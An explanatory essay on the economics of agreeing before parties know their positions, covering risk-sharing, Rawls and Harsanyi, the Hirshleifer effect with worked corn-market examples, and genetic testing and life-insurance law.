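# Why agreements are easier before the parties know who will win

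## What it means to agree before positions are known

People who have to divide something or live under a common rule often agree more easily when none of them knows who will come out ahead. Economists, lawyers and political philosophers have written about this since the middle of the twentieth century, and the pattern appears in insurance, constitutions, treaties and contracts between companies. Sometimes, though, early ignorance makes no difference or does harm.

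Suppose Anna and Ben open a bakery together. One of them will probably want to leave some day, and the other will then have to buy out the leaver's half. At the start, neither knows who will leave. A low price would hurt whoever leaves and help whoever stays, so neither has much reason to hold out for a low price or a high one. Five years later, Anna has a job offer in another city, and they both know that every extra dollar she gets for her half will come from Ben. Agreeing on a buyout clause would have taken them an afternoon at the start, but now it may take a year and require lawyers.

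Ex ante means before the parties learn how things turned out for them, and ex post means after. Lawyers also use these terms for two ways of judging a rule. They can ask ex post whether it settles a particular dispute fairly, or ask ex ante, as Legal Theory Lexicon's *The Veil of Ignorance* (2003) describes it, whether it will have good consequences in similar future cases.

The gain from settling early comes from avoiding a gamble. Suppose the bakery is worth $500,000 when one partner leaves. Without a clause, the leaver is in a hurry and gets only $100,000, while the other partner keeps $400,000. Before they know who will leave, each partner has an even chance of either amount, which averages $250,000. Most people would rather have $250,000 for certain. This preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of the gamble is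 the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble. How far it falls below the average depends on the person, but under the common textbook assumption that satisfaction grows with the square root of money, it is $225,000 here.

Each partner would therefore give up as much as $25,000 to be rid of the gamble. If they sign a clause that fixes the price at $250,000, both end up with $250,000 whoever leaves, and together they value that outcome $50,000 more than the gamble. This $50,000 is the surplus, the amount an agreement leaves to divide after each party has received the certainty equivalent of having no deal. The surplus comes entirely from removing a risk, and it disappears once Anna gets her offer. From then on, having no deal means $100,000 for her and $400,000 for Ben, which adds up to the whole value of the firm, and any price above $100,000 leaves Ben worse off. Economists call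 the loss of such gains through early public news the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

### Choosing without knowing who one is

Another line of thought uses ignorance to define fairness. The economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and John Harsanyi, in 1953, independently imagined an observer who compares whole societies without knowing which place in them would be his own, and who has an equal chance of landing in each (Mongin 2001, *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*). In the standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a rational person ranks gambles by their average utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. So the observer ranks societies by the average utility of their members. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*,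 Harsanyi (1955) added that the observer must imagine having other people's tastes as well as their incomes, and must judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it.

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value in life. He doubted that people who see themselves as equals would accept worse prospects for some merely because others gained more. He argued that they would first secure equal basic rights, then allow inequalities only if these benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

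Two invented societies make the disagreement plain. In one, three people have welfare levels of 12, 9 and 3; in the other they have 7, 6 and 5. The averages are 8 and 6, so Harsanyi's observer takes the first. Rawls's parties look at the worst position in each and take the second, because 5 is more than 3. (The figures are only a rough guide to Rawls, who counted rights, opportunities and income and not utility.)

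Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what people would choose behind a veil, mostly because they treat the odds differently. Harsanyi moves from "I do not know which position is mine" to "each position is equally likely". Mongin thinks this step especially easy to attack, since having no idea of the odds is different from knowing that they are even. Rawls would not let the parties use probabilities at all. Mongin concludes that no version of Harsanyi's argument gets from impartiality to utilitarianism, the view that the best society is the one with the most welfare. But Rawls and Harsanyi agree on the point that matters for bargaining, which is that someone who cannot tell which position will be his cannot tilt the rule in its favour.

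Rawls says that the situation behind his veil is purely hypothetical. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) wanted an argument about people as they are. They define a constitution as a set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within. Chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, considers a person who must choose a voting rule for a long run of unspecified future decisions. He expects to win some and lose others but cannot tell which, so self-interest leads him to a rule that suits an average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare him to a player settling the rules of a card game before the deal. No player knows which rule would help him in a given hand, so all of them can look for the rules that make the best game.

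Buchanan and Tullock also describe what this person would need to hold out for a rule that favours his own side. He would have to foresee which issues will come up and how some of them would end under the generally efficient rule. He would need another rule under which he would gain more on those issues than he would lose on everything else. Everyone else would also have to consent to it. Buchanan and Tullock grant that people may often know enough about the issues and the outcomes. But they think weighing the gains against the losses would require something close to omniscience, and the need for general consent rules out a provision written for one identifiable group.

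Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge a limit to the argument. If a society is split into lasting groups and one is already dominant when the rules are written, its members, on economic grounds alone, "would never rationally choose" to give the others an equal part. They add that readers should not make too much of this, because some movement between groups is enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent. That is a fair reply for a society whose members change jobs, marry and move house, but it is less reassuring for a bargain among a few parties whose relative strength everyone can see.

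### How a real veil differs from the imagined one

Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Rawls's chooser knows how a rule will treat A and B but not whether she is A or B. Actual decision-makers nearly always know who they are, but they may not know whether A or B will gain more from the rule, which Vermeule calls distributive uncertainty. Anna, for example, knows who she is but not whether the price clause will be good for her.

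Real veils are also partial, since people have some idea of where they will end up. Legal scholars often imagine a veil that hides only one fact, such as which side of a lawsuit a person will be on. The Legal Theory Lexicon gives the example of a rule under which a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyer but a losing plaintiff never pays the defendant's. Someone who might end up on either side could well reject it. A liability insurer already knows it would oppose the rule, because it is usually on the defending side.

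Suppose the veil in the bakery example is only partial. Anna is known to be restless, and both partners think there is a three in four chance that she will be the one to leave. Under the same square-root assumption, having no clause is now worth about $156,000 to her and $306,000 to Ben. A surplus of $37,500 remains, three quarters of the original, but Ben will refuse an even split because $250,000 is less than having no clause is worth to him. Both would sign a clause that gave Ben $325,000 and Anna $175,000 whoever leaves. The even split fails once the chance that Anna leaves passes about 58 per cent. If p is that chance, the surplus is $200,000 × p × (1 − p), which is $18,000 at nine in ten and zero at certainty. In this case, a little knowledge about who will leave rules out equal terms well before it rules out a deal, though other assumptions would move these thresholds.

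The imagined agreement also differs from the real one in its binding force. Critics of Rawls, including the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot oblige anybody. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* is that Rawls meant the veil to help people work out what they already believe about justice, not to create new duties. A partnership contract does create new duties, so a partner can break it.

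### Why not knowing helps

Ignorance can help people agree in three ways, and they are easy to run together because in ordinary cases they all operate at once.

One is insurance, as in the bakery calculation. It works only for people who dislike risk. Partners who did not mind the gamble would value it at its average of $250,000 each, so a clause would not benefit them as insurance.

Another reason to settle early has to do with judgement. Once Anna knows that she is selling, she remembers that she brought in the restaurant customers, while Ben remembers that he got up at three every morning. Both may sincerely want a fair price and still disagree by $80,000 about what it is. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, which means judging what is fair or likely in a way that favours one's own side, without noticing it. Before the offer came, neither partner had a side to favour. This bias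 doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, so even partners who cared only about average outcomes could avoid a quarrel by settling early.

Knowing their positions also gives some parties leverage. If Anna has to move by June, Ben can hold out for a price of $100,000 even if he knows it is unfairly low. Rawls made a similar objection to John Locke's version of the social contract, in which the parties know their wealth and standing from the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, people in a strong position could then use their "threat advantage" to get favourable terms, and the likely result is a state in which only a small class of propertied men can vote. Behind a veil of ignorance, nobody can use this leverage because nobody knows who has it. Leverage affects the terms of a deal more than whether the parties reach one, however, since weak parties often accept a strong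 party's terms. A deal is at risk when the strong party does well enough without one, or when the weak party would rather have nothing than accept the offer.

### What exactly the parties do not know

"Not knowing" covers several conditions that have different effects. In the bakery example so far, the partners have faced distributive uncertainty, which means they know what the firm is worth but not who will leave it.

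They might instead be unsure about the stakes, meaning how large the total will be, whoever gets it. In ten years the bakery might be worth $50,000, or a supermarket chain might pay $5 million for it. Anna and Ben share that risk, and no clause between them can remove it for both. This uncertainty could make them more or less willing to sign. A share of a fortune that may never arrive can seem easy to promise, but a cautious person may refuse to sign away half of something whose size she cannot guess.

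The partners are behind a veil only if neither of them knows their own position. Suppose Anna has already accepted the job and has not told Ben. She would gladly sign the $250,000 clause, but she would have found a reason not to if she had secretly decided to stay. Her eagerness is therefore bad news for Ben, and if he thinks it through he will not sign, even though both of them would have gained from the clause if neither had known anything. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. Buyers know their own risk and the insurer does not, so mainly high-risk people buy.

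### Two standing difficulties

An agreement made early still has to hold once the parties learn their positions. A party may then renege, which means breaking the agreement because keeping it has become a disadvantage. Agreements that work as insurance create this temptation because they take money from whoever turns out lucky. When Anna leaves, the clause costs Ben $150,000 compared with having no clause. The wider the gap between the two outcomes, the more the partners gain by insuring against it, and the more one of them can later gain by reneging. Anna can at least go to court if Ben does. Buchanan and Tullock faced a milder version of this problem with their book. They wrote that each of them would later be tempted to take private credit for the good parts and blame the other for the mistakes, so they recorded who had done what in a jointly signed preface. Tullock got the main credit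 for the model in the sixth chapter.

The other difficulty is that people who agree early know less about everything, including whether the terms are good. Vermeule points out that when a rule reduces bias by withholding information, the loss of that information can outweigh even a large gain in neutrality. Anna and Ben might write a formula that values the firm by its ovens and its lease, and later find that most of the value lies in a recipe. If they waited a few years, they could write a better formula, but by then they would probably also know which of them wants to sell.

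## Hirshleifer's market, where early public news destroys insurance

The bakery partners lost a surplus of $50,000 when one of them got a job offer. Hirshleifer came upon this kind of loss in a 1971 paper about the rewards for invention, *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*. Most economists then held that private firms do too little research, because rivals can copy an invention and the inventor gets only part of the benefit. Hirshleifer pointed out an incentive that pushes the other way. Someone who learns a fact before anyone else can trade on it, and the profit may be large even if the fact is of no use to society. He illustrated this with a small imaginary market in which some people learn early what everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather.

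### A market for corn

The market has one good, corn, and two dates, now and next year. Each person has 100 units now and will harvest 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. They all think the probability of a good year is 0.6. They cannot store corn, but they can trade claims to it. A good-year claim entitles its owner to one unit next year only if the year is good, and a bad-year claim entitles its owner to one unit only if the year is bad.

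Hirshleifer measures each person's satisfaction by the natural logarithm of the corn he eats at each date. Every extra unit adds less than the one before, so these people are risk-averse. Each person's average, or "expected", utility is ln 100 + 0.6 × ln 200 + 0.4 × ln 80, which is 9.537.

Since they all own the same things and want the same things, nobody trades, and prices settle where people are content to keep what they have. In units of present corn, a good-year claim costs 0.3 and a bad-year claim 0.5. The bad-year claim costs more, even though a bad year is less likely, because corn will be scarcer then.

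Now suppose that one woman learns in secret that the year will be good. She sells her 80 bad-year claims, which only she knows are worthless, at the usual price for 40 units and spends the proceeds on 133.3 more good-year claims. She will eat 333.3 units next year, while her neighbours eat 200. If she had learned that the year would be bad, she would have sold her good-year claims for 60 units, bought bad-year claims, and eaten 200 units while her neighbours ate 80. Before she knows what the news will be, access to it raises her expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210, which is worth about as much to her as 40 per cent more corn at both dates.

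She can do better still by speculating. After hearing that the year will be good, she can put everything she owns into good-year claims at 0.3, tell everybody the news, and sell some of the claims when the price reaches 0.5. This strategy gives her an expected utility of 10.883. All of her gain comes from the people who traded with her at the old prices.

If an announcement instead tells the whole market that the year will be good, the price of a good-year claim rises to 0.5 and the price of a bad-year claim falls to zero. Nobody can sell a worthless claim, so everyone eats 200 units. If the news is bad, everyone eats 80. Expected utility before the announcement is 9.537, the same as with no announcement, so Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for such news.

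These people don't lose anything from the early news either. Their harvests rise and fall together, and in a bad year there are 80 units per person however they divide them. They face uncertainty about the stakes but no distributive uncertainty, so they had no insurance to lose.

The gap between 10.210 and 9.537 still matters for agreements because it measures how badly each person wants to be the only one who knows. People will spend real resources to learn something before their neighbours do, and Hirshleifer compares this spending to mining gold to have more money, which raises prices and makes nobody richer on average. His historical example is Eli Whitney, who spent years and a lot of money defending his patent on the cotton gin, mostly without success. Whitney was the first person to know that cotton land was about to change in value, and he could have bet on it. A shared veil of ignorance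 is fragile because everyone behind it would likewise profit from a private look. It is harder to say whether traders in a real financial market learn too much or too little. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, derive conditions for either result when prices reveal part of what traders know.

### When people own different things

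In the fifth section of his paper, Hirshleifer lets endowments differ, so that some people hold mostly good-year claims and others mostly bad-year claims. Announcing the state of the world before trading starts makes one group richer and the other poorer, and nobody knows in advance which group will gain. The prospect of an announcement therefore adds this risk to the existing risk about the harvest. He writes that a community of risk-averse people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state of the world before they have traded.

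That remark is the origin of the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer did not think the situation typical. He argued that trading and learning go on continuously, so it is more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when the news comes, and then unequal endowments give them no reason to want it or fear it. This is plausible for a grain exchange, but much less so for two partners or two governments that learn something before they begin to bargain, because they are still at their starting positions.

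Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze with first seeing that information can have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with putting the argument into a model of a whole market. Drèze published his article in French in 1960. When he translated it for a collection of his essays, he kept "paradox" in the title because, as Dionne (1987) explains in *Economic Decisions Under Uncertainty, par Jacques H. Drèze*, the article describes cases in which more information has a negative value.

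Two farmers are enough to show the loss. Farmer A works a dry hillside and will harvest 160 units if the year is wet and 40 if it is dry. Farmer B works a river meadow that floods, so he will harvest 40 if it is wet and 160 if it is dry. The odds are even, and both have the logarithmic utility of the corn market. Each faces a gamble that averages 100, but its certainty equivalent is only 80. (With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, and 160 × 40 is 6,400.)

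They can sign a contract under which whoever has the good harvest gives the other 60 units. Each then has 100 whatever the weather. The surplus is 20 units apiece, or 40 in all.

If a reliable forecaster announces a wet year before the farmers sign, there will be no contract. Farmer A has 160 coming and no reason to part with any of it, because B can offer in return only corn from a dry year that won't happen. The day before the announcement, each farmer therefore still faces the gamble worth 80, and each would have given up to 20 units to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. If the forecaster speaks after they sign, A hands over 60 units, perhaps with regret, and both have 100, just as they would have without the announcement.

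Most forecasts are uncertain, and an uncertain forecast destroys only part of the insurance. Suppose a forecast is right three times in four, and the farmers insure each other at those odds after hearing it. If the forecast is rain, A's expected harvest is 130 and B's is 70, and each can trade his uncertain harvest for that amount, guaranteed. They can still insure against the forecast being wrong, but no longer against the forecast itself.

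| Order of events | What each farmer ends up with | Value to him beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, then announcement | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast right 3 times in 4, then contract | 130 or 70 | 95.4 |
| Forecast right 9 times in 10, then contract | 148 or 52 | 87.7 |
| Certain announcement, no contract | 160 or 40 | 80 |

A weak forecast does little harm. Even when the forecast is right three times in four, each farmer loses less than 5 of the 20 units at stake. Most of the loss comes as the forecast approaches certainty.

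Rough evidence from financial markets fits this account. Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve has routinely announced interest-rate changes on dates known in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates between meetings. According to Hatchondo, Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the two surprise cuts. They inferred that the surprise cuts may have hurt people who would otherwise have hedged, meaning insured themselves by trading. This inference assumes that many of the traders were hedging rather than betting, which trading volume alone does not show.

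### Who has to dislike risk

Risk-neutral farmers, who care only about averages, would value both the gamble and the contract at 100, so an early announcement would not make them worse off.

Suppose the total to divide, T, is the same in every state. Without a deal, each party faces a gamble with average m and certainty equivalent c. The surplus from a deal is T minus the sum of the c's. The parties together always receive T, so the m's add up to T, and the surplus equals the sum of m − c over all parties. Economists call m − c the risk premium, and for each bakery partner it was $25,000. It is zero for a risk-neutral party and positive for a risk-averse one with something at risk, so insurance can create a surplus only if at least one party is risk-averse.

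Insurance can benefit both parties even if only one is risk-averse. If A is risk-averse and B is not, B can take on the whole risk. B might guarantee A 90 units in any weather and keep the remaining 110. A prefers 90 to a gamble worth 80, and B prefers 110 to an average of 100, so the surplus is 20. Insurance companies make their money from contracts like this. If neither party minds risk, as may be true of two rival powers that would gamble for a larger share of the world's wealth, an early pact gives neither any benefit as insurance.

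Risk aversion alone doesn't make trade worthwhile, though, since everyone in the corn market was risk-averse and still had nothing to gain from it. When the group's total varies, contracts can remove only the risk that comes from how that total is divided.

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, shows how easily economists can overlook this. They often simplify an economy into a single "representative agent", an imaginary person who owns everything and whose demand matches that of the whole economy. In economies where this simplification works, better public information before trading makes every real person worse off, yet the representative agent is indifferent to it. In the two-farmer example, an imaginary farmer who owned both farms would harvest 200 units in any weather, so he would not care when he heard the forecast. According to Hatchondo,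 Schlee also found that better information typically hurts everyone when the total is fixed or when some people are risk-neutral.

### Gains that do not come from insurance

Risk-neutral parties can have other reasons to agree, such as avoiding a wasteful fight. If the two farmers would otherwise quarrel over the harvest and spoil 20 units of it, a settlement saves them 20 units whatever their attitude to risk. They can still save those units by settling after an announcement, because the quarrel would be just as wasteful then. Here, signing early helps only if the parties find it harder to settle once they know their positions, whether because of self-serving bias or because one of them now has leverage.

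Parties may also value the same thing differently in different states. Hirshleifer's people get the same satisfaction from a unit of corn in any year, but suppose that A keeps cattle that need corn in dry years, so a dry-year unit is worth 2 to him and a wet-year unit 1. B has to feed sheep stranded by floods in wet years, so his values are reversed. With no deal, each expects a value of 120 on average. If A promises B his whole wet-year harvest in return for B's whole dry-year harvest, each expects 200. Each gains 80 even though both are risk-neutral. An early announcement of the weather eliminates this gain, because the farmer who would hand over his harvest can't be paid in corn from a year that will not happen. If they had money as well as corn, B could buy A's grain after a forecast of a wet year, and they would avoid most of the loss.

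Disagreement about the odds is a third source of trade, and Hirshleifer thought it probably more important in practice than the fear of news. When people disagree, each expects the truth to prove them right, so each wants it revealed. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society, because it identifies the faster horse for breeding. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 by betting. No owner would pay $100 alone to win $90, but several confident owners will share the cost, so society spends $100 on information worth $5.

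The same confidence can prevent insurance. If each farmer is convinced that his own kind of weather is the likelier one, and puts its probability above about 66 per cent, both will refuse a certain 100 because each thinks his gamble is worth more. At 80 per cent, each values his gamble at 121 units. Together that makes 242, but there are only 200 units to divide, and no contract appeals to both. Beyond 80 per cent they would sign a contract again, but it would be a bet that widened the gap between what they end up with. For early agreement to work as insurance, the parties must not know the outcome, and they must also roughly agree on the probabilities.

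### When it pays to hear the news early

So far the news has changed only who owns what, but people usually also act on what they learn. Hirshleifer adds this to the corn market by letting everyone give up one unit of present corn to grow 2½ extra units next year. They must choose in advance whether the extra corn will grow in a good year or in a bad one. Hirshleifer (1967) works out the break-even yields in an early draft, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*. At the starting prices, growing for a good year is worthwhile only if it yields more than 3.3 units, and growing for a bad year only if it yields more than 2. Since the yield is 2½, everyone prepares for a bad year and will have 82.5 units if it comes.

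If the whole market then learns that the year will be good, everyone switches and harvests 202.5 units instead of 200. Public news now has social value, though in this example it is worth only about as much as 0.4 per cent more corn at both dates. Private news gives the community no extra corn. The woman who secretly knows that the year will be good still prepares for a bad one, because bad-year claims sell for more, and she makes a large profit by selling them before the truth comes out.

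Suppose that hearing the forecast in time would let both farmers plant better and raise every harvest by some percentage. Without a contract, each farmer's gamble would be worth 80 plus that percentage, compared with a certain 100 if they sign and hear nothing. Early news is the better choice only if it raises harvests by more than a quarter. But if they sign in winter and hear the forecast in spring, they can have both the insurance and the better planting. Hatchondo quotes an economist named Marshall on the case in which news must come before people can insure: "at best its impact can be counteracted by prior insurance". The harm comes from the order of events, so the farmers can easily avoid it whenever they can control that order.

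Sometimes people cannot insure against a risk because the contract they need does not exist. Economists call a market complete when people can buy a claim on every possible state of the world, and incomplete when some claims are missing. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, note that with complete markets, public news before trading cannot improve welfare for people who start out uninformed. With incomplete markets, news also has an opposing effect, because people can insure more precisely against the risks they can still insure after it arrives. They call this the Blackwell effect, after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied how much a single decision-maker gains from better information. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, treat the value of information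 as the net result of this effect and the Hirshleifer effect.

Gottardi and Rahi give an example in which each effect is the larger one in turn. Two people face two shocks, and each shock takes from one of them what it gives to the other. Call the first a weather shock of 10 units and the second a price shock of 5. Only two securities are on sale. By buying one and selling the other, the two people can insure most of the weather shock. To insure the price shock, they would have to trade in one direction if the weather is wet and in the opposite direction if it is dry. They don't know which it will be, so they leave the price shock uninsured. In the model, the harm from an uninsured shock is proportional to the square of its size, so the weather shock can do 100 points of harm and the price shock 25. If the securities remove nine tenths of the harm from the weather, 10 + 25, or 35 points,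 remain.

After an early weather report, the two people know which way to trade, and they insure the price shock completely. But they can no longer insure the weather, and the harm rises from 35 points to 100. An early report on prices takes away no insurance, since they had none against that shock, and once they know the price they can insure the weather fully, so the harm falls from 35 to 25. If the sizes of the shocks were reversed, even the weather report would help them. So whether early news hurts depends on whether it concerns a risk that people were able to share.

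Gottardi and Rahi also prove that in nearly every economy of the type they study, if enough markets are missing, some possible piece of news makes everyone worse off and another makes everyone better off. At this level of generality, they cannot identify which news is harmful and which is helpful. They find that a planner with the same news and the same securities could always improve on the original outcome. In the weather example, the planner would let people keep the trades they had made before the report and add new ones after it, which would cut the harm to 10 points. The effect of better information also depends on which securities people can trade. In *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets*, Green (1981) found that it could raise or lower welfare when people could trade only simple futures, which are promises to deliver at a fixed price. When they could also trade options,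 which give a right to buy or sell without an obligation, better information was almost surely beneficial.

All of these results assume that people start out equally ignorant. If some already know more than others, publishing what they know can help. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in a reply to Hirshleifer, agree that new public information has no social value in his corn market, but they find that spreading existing private information does. For the same reason, they argue, new private information can be harmful even if it costs nothing to produce. Life insurers face this problem with private genetic tests. Hatchondo describes a subtler case, in which a person who has had bad luck assumes that many others have too. When he sees a low share price, he attributes it to other people's need for cash and thinks the shares are a bargain. He then keeps a risk that he ought to sell to somebody richer. Better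 information brings people's beliefs closer together, which can get them to share risk again, and in some cases this benefit outweighs the Hirshleifer effect.

*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) combines production and missing contracts in one model. Everyone owns a piece of capital, such as a plot of land, without knowing how productive it will be, and nobody can write an insurance contract that depends on the result. But people can sell their own capital before its quality is revealed and buy small pieces of everyone else's. Since all the plots look alike at that point, they sell at one price. Sellers get rid of their risk without passing it on, because each buyer holds pieces of so many plots that the good and bad ones cancel out. Gaballo and Ordoñez describe this as trade under a veil of ignorance.

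If a government publishes the quality of every plot, this trade stops. Working somebody else's land involves an extra cost, so once both sides know what a plot is worth, the most a buyer will pay is less than the least its owner will accept. Publication does let owners adjust how hard they work to what their own plots will yield. It does more harm than good when this adjustment brings little benefit compared with trading plots. That is more likely when labour contributes little to output, when people find it hard to change their hours, and when the extra cost of working other people's land is small.

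Even if the news stays secret, owners in this model share less risk than would be good for them. Each considers only his own risk when he decides how much of his land to sell, and ignores that every plot on the market helps other people spread their risk. Gaballo and Ordoñez suggest that a government could subsidise sales, or that a mutual fund could pool the plots and give each contributor a share.

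## Genetic tests and life insurance

A medical test can leave people without life insurance, just as an early forecast left Hirshleifer's farmers uninsured. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, Smith's "classic example" of the Hirshleifer effect is the public disclosure of who has a disease before anyone has written an insurance contract. Several governments have tried to prevent this by law, and their attempts show how hard it is to restore ignorance once a test exists.

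### One pool of buyers

Suppose 1,000 people of the same age each want a policy that pays their family $100,000 if they die before it ends. Ten of them carry a gene that will kill them by then and the other 990 will outlive the policy, but nobody knows who the ten are. The insurer will pay out $1 million, so the fair premium, which just covers the claims, is $1,000 each.

These people would pay more than that. If a buyer's family has $125,000 while the buyer is alive but would have $25,000 if the buyer died uninsured, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of money, the policy is worth about $1,996 to each buyer. The surplus across the whole pool is nearly $1 million.

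Suppose that a test identifies the ten and everybody can see the results. The insurer will charge each of the ten $100,000 for a $100,000 policy, which gives them no insurance, and the other 990 don't need any. This loss of insurance is called the Hirshleifer effect, and it happens even though nobody has private information and the insurer prices every risk correctly.

If only the people who take the test see the results, the insurer still charges everyone $1,000. The ten people who learn they are certain to claim buy insurance and the other 990 do not, so the insurer collects $10,000 and owes $1 million. Raising the price doesn't help, because the only customers left are certain to claim. This is adverse selection, and it happens because customers know their results and the insurer doesn't. Publishing the results would inform the insurer too, but it would bring back the Hirshleifer effect.

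Adverse selection also harms people who have never taken the test. Suppose that those with clear results drop out, while known carriers and untested people stay:

| Share of the pool tested | Buyers | Premium needed to cover the claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 per cent | 901 | $1,110 |
| 50 per cent | 505 | $1,980 |
| 60 per cent | 406 | $2,463 |

An untested person still has a 1 per cent chance of dying early and will not pay more than $1,996. The pool therefore lasts, at rising prices, until slightly more than half its members know their results, when all the untested people leave at once.

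### Laws that bar insurers from knowing

Many countries forbid insurers to ask for genetic test results or to use them. The insurer then has to treat carriers like everyone else, and people can take a test without worrying that it will cost them their cover. The rules differ a good deal, and this is how they stood in October 2026:

| Country | Rule | Does it cover life insurance? | When life insurers may still use results |
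|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, 2008 | No, only health insurance | Whenever state law allows it |
| Canada | Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, 2017 | Yes | The act generally bars them from doing so |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary code agreed by government and insurers | Yes | For large policies or certain disorders, such as Huntington's disease |
| Australia | Act of 2026, in force since 8 October | Yes | When the customer volunteers a result, consents in writing and is no worse off |

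An American who learns she has a high risk of breast cancer can keep her health insurance at the normal price, but a life insurer can refuse her unless her state forbids it. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) reports that some states have passed their own bans for other kinds of insurance. Its latest version, from May 2026, also compares the Canadian and British rules.

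The British code is an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body. It covers life insurance, income protection and critical illness cover, which pays a lump sum when the policyholder is diagnosed with a listed disease. According to RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*, the two sides review the code every three years to see whether changes in the available tests or the insurance market justify revising how it applies.

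Australia also had a voluntary arrangement, a moratorium that its life insurance industry body introduced in 2019. Insurers could ask for genetic test results only for larger policies, such as those with more than A$500,000 of death cover. Researchers at Monash University concluded in 2023 that the moratorium did not prevent discrimination, and in April 2026 Parliament passed a ban to replace it. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, reports that the ban began on 8 October, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million. The financial regulator enforces it, and a complaints authority hears disputes.

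Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that the Australian ban protects test results and also the fact that a person or a relative has taken, plans to take or has been advised to take a test. Insurers may not offer incentives for this information or request complete medical records that could contain it. Customers have no duty to disclose it, so an insurer cannot later refuse a claim because they withheld it. But insurers may ask about diseases that a doctor has diagnosed in the customer or a relative, even if the diagnosis came from a genetic test.

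### Do people avoid tests because of insurers?

The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance*, described insurers' use of genetic test results as a "powerful disincentive" to testing. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* reports that Australia's life insurers supported the ban on this practice and said it would increase testing.

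The evidence for this claim is weaker. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues, who offered a free test to people whose relatives carried a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Of these people, 57 per cent declined, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. This was before the 2008 act, when that fear was more realistic than it would be now. The figure includes people who declined for other reasons, so it does not show how many would have taken the test if insurers had been unable to see the result.

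Huntington's disease shows how strong the reasons for avoiding a genetic test can be, apart from insurance. It is an inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later, after a long decline. A child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene. A reliable test has existed since 1993, but only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk take it. There is no cure, and many fear that they could not live with a bad result, which a law about insurance does not change.

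### What carriers do with a private result

In *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2009, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2010), Oster, Shoulson and colleagues tested whether people who know their risk buy more insurance. They looked at long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. This market suited the question because American insurers chose not to collect some information about applicants' risk. Their forms asked whether applicants had a diagnosis of Huntington's disease, but not whether they carried the gene or had a parent with the disease.

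The data came from a study that enrolled about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada around 1999. Each had a close relative, usually a parent, with the disease, but had no symptoms and had not taken the test. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months, and roughly one in ten took the test on their own initiative during those years. For comparison, Oster and colleagues used people aged 65 or under from a national survey of older Americans.

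In the national survey, 9.9 per cent of people had long-term care insurance. Among untested people at risk, the figure was 24.8 per cent. It was 49.2 per cent among people who had learned that they carried the gene and 18.8 per cent among those who had learned that they did not. Most of the increase among carriers came after the test. Known carriers have more reason to buy the insurance because they get back almost $4 for each dollar of premium, compared with about 82 cents for an average buyer.

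The comparison between carriers and non-carriers is the most convincing, since chance alone decides which of them inherits the gene, but it is also the smallest. It has 71 observations of carriers and 32 of non-carriers, some of them repeated interviews with the same people. Oster and colleagues also could not see the test results, so they inferred them from later symptoms or from what participants thought their chances of carrying the gene were. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, the gap between the two groups was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The much larger gap between people at risk and the general population is more certain.

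Oster and colleagues then modelled how many such buyers an insurer could serve before it changed whom it sold to, assuming a single insurer that charges everyone the same price. While informed carriers are rare, the insurer can still make a profit by serving everybody. Once they exceed about 2.5 per cent of the population (5 per cent under another assumption about demand), it abruptly stops selling to ordinary customers and charges carriers a much higher price. Below this threshold, secrecy raises customers' total gains, because carriers gain far more than the others lose. Above it, secrecy benefits nobody. Carriers already pay the full price, and ordinary customers go without insurance because the insurer can't tell them apart from carriers.

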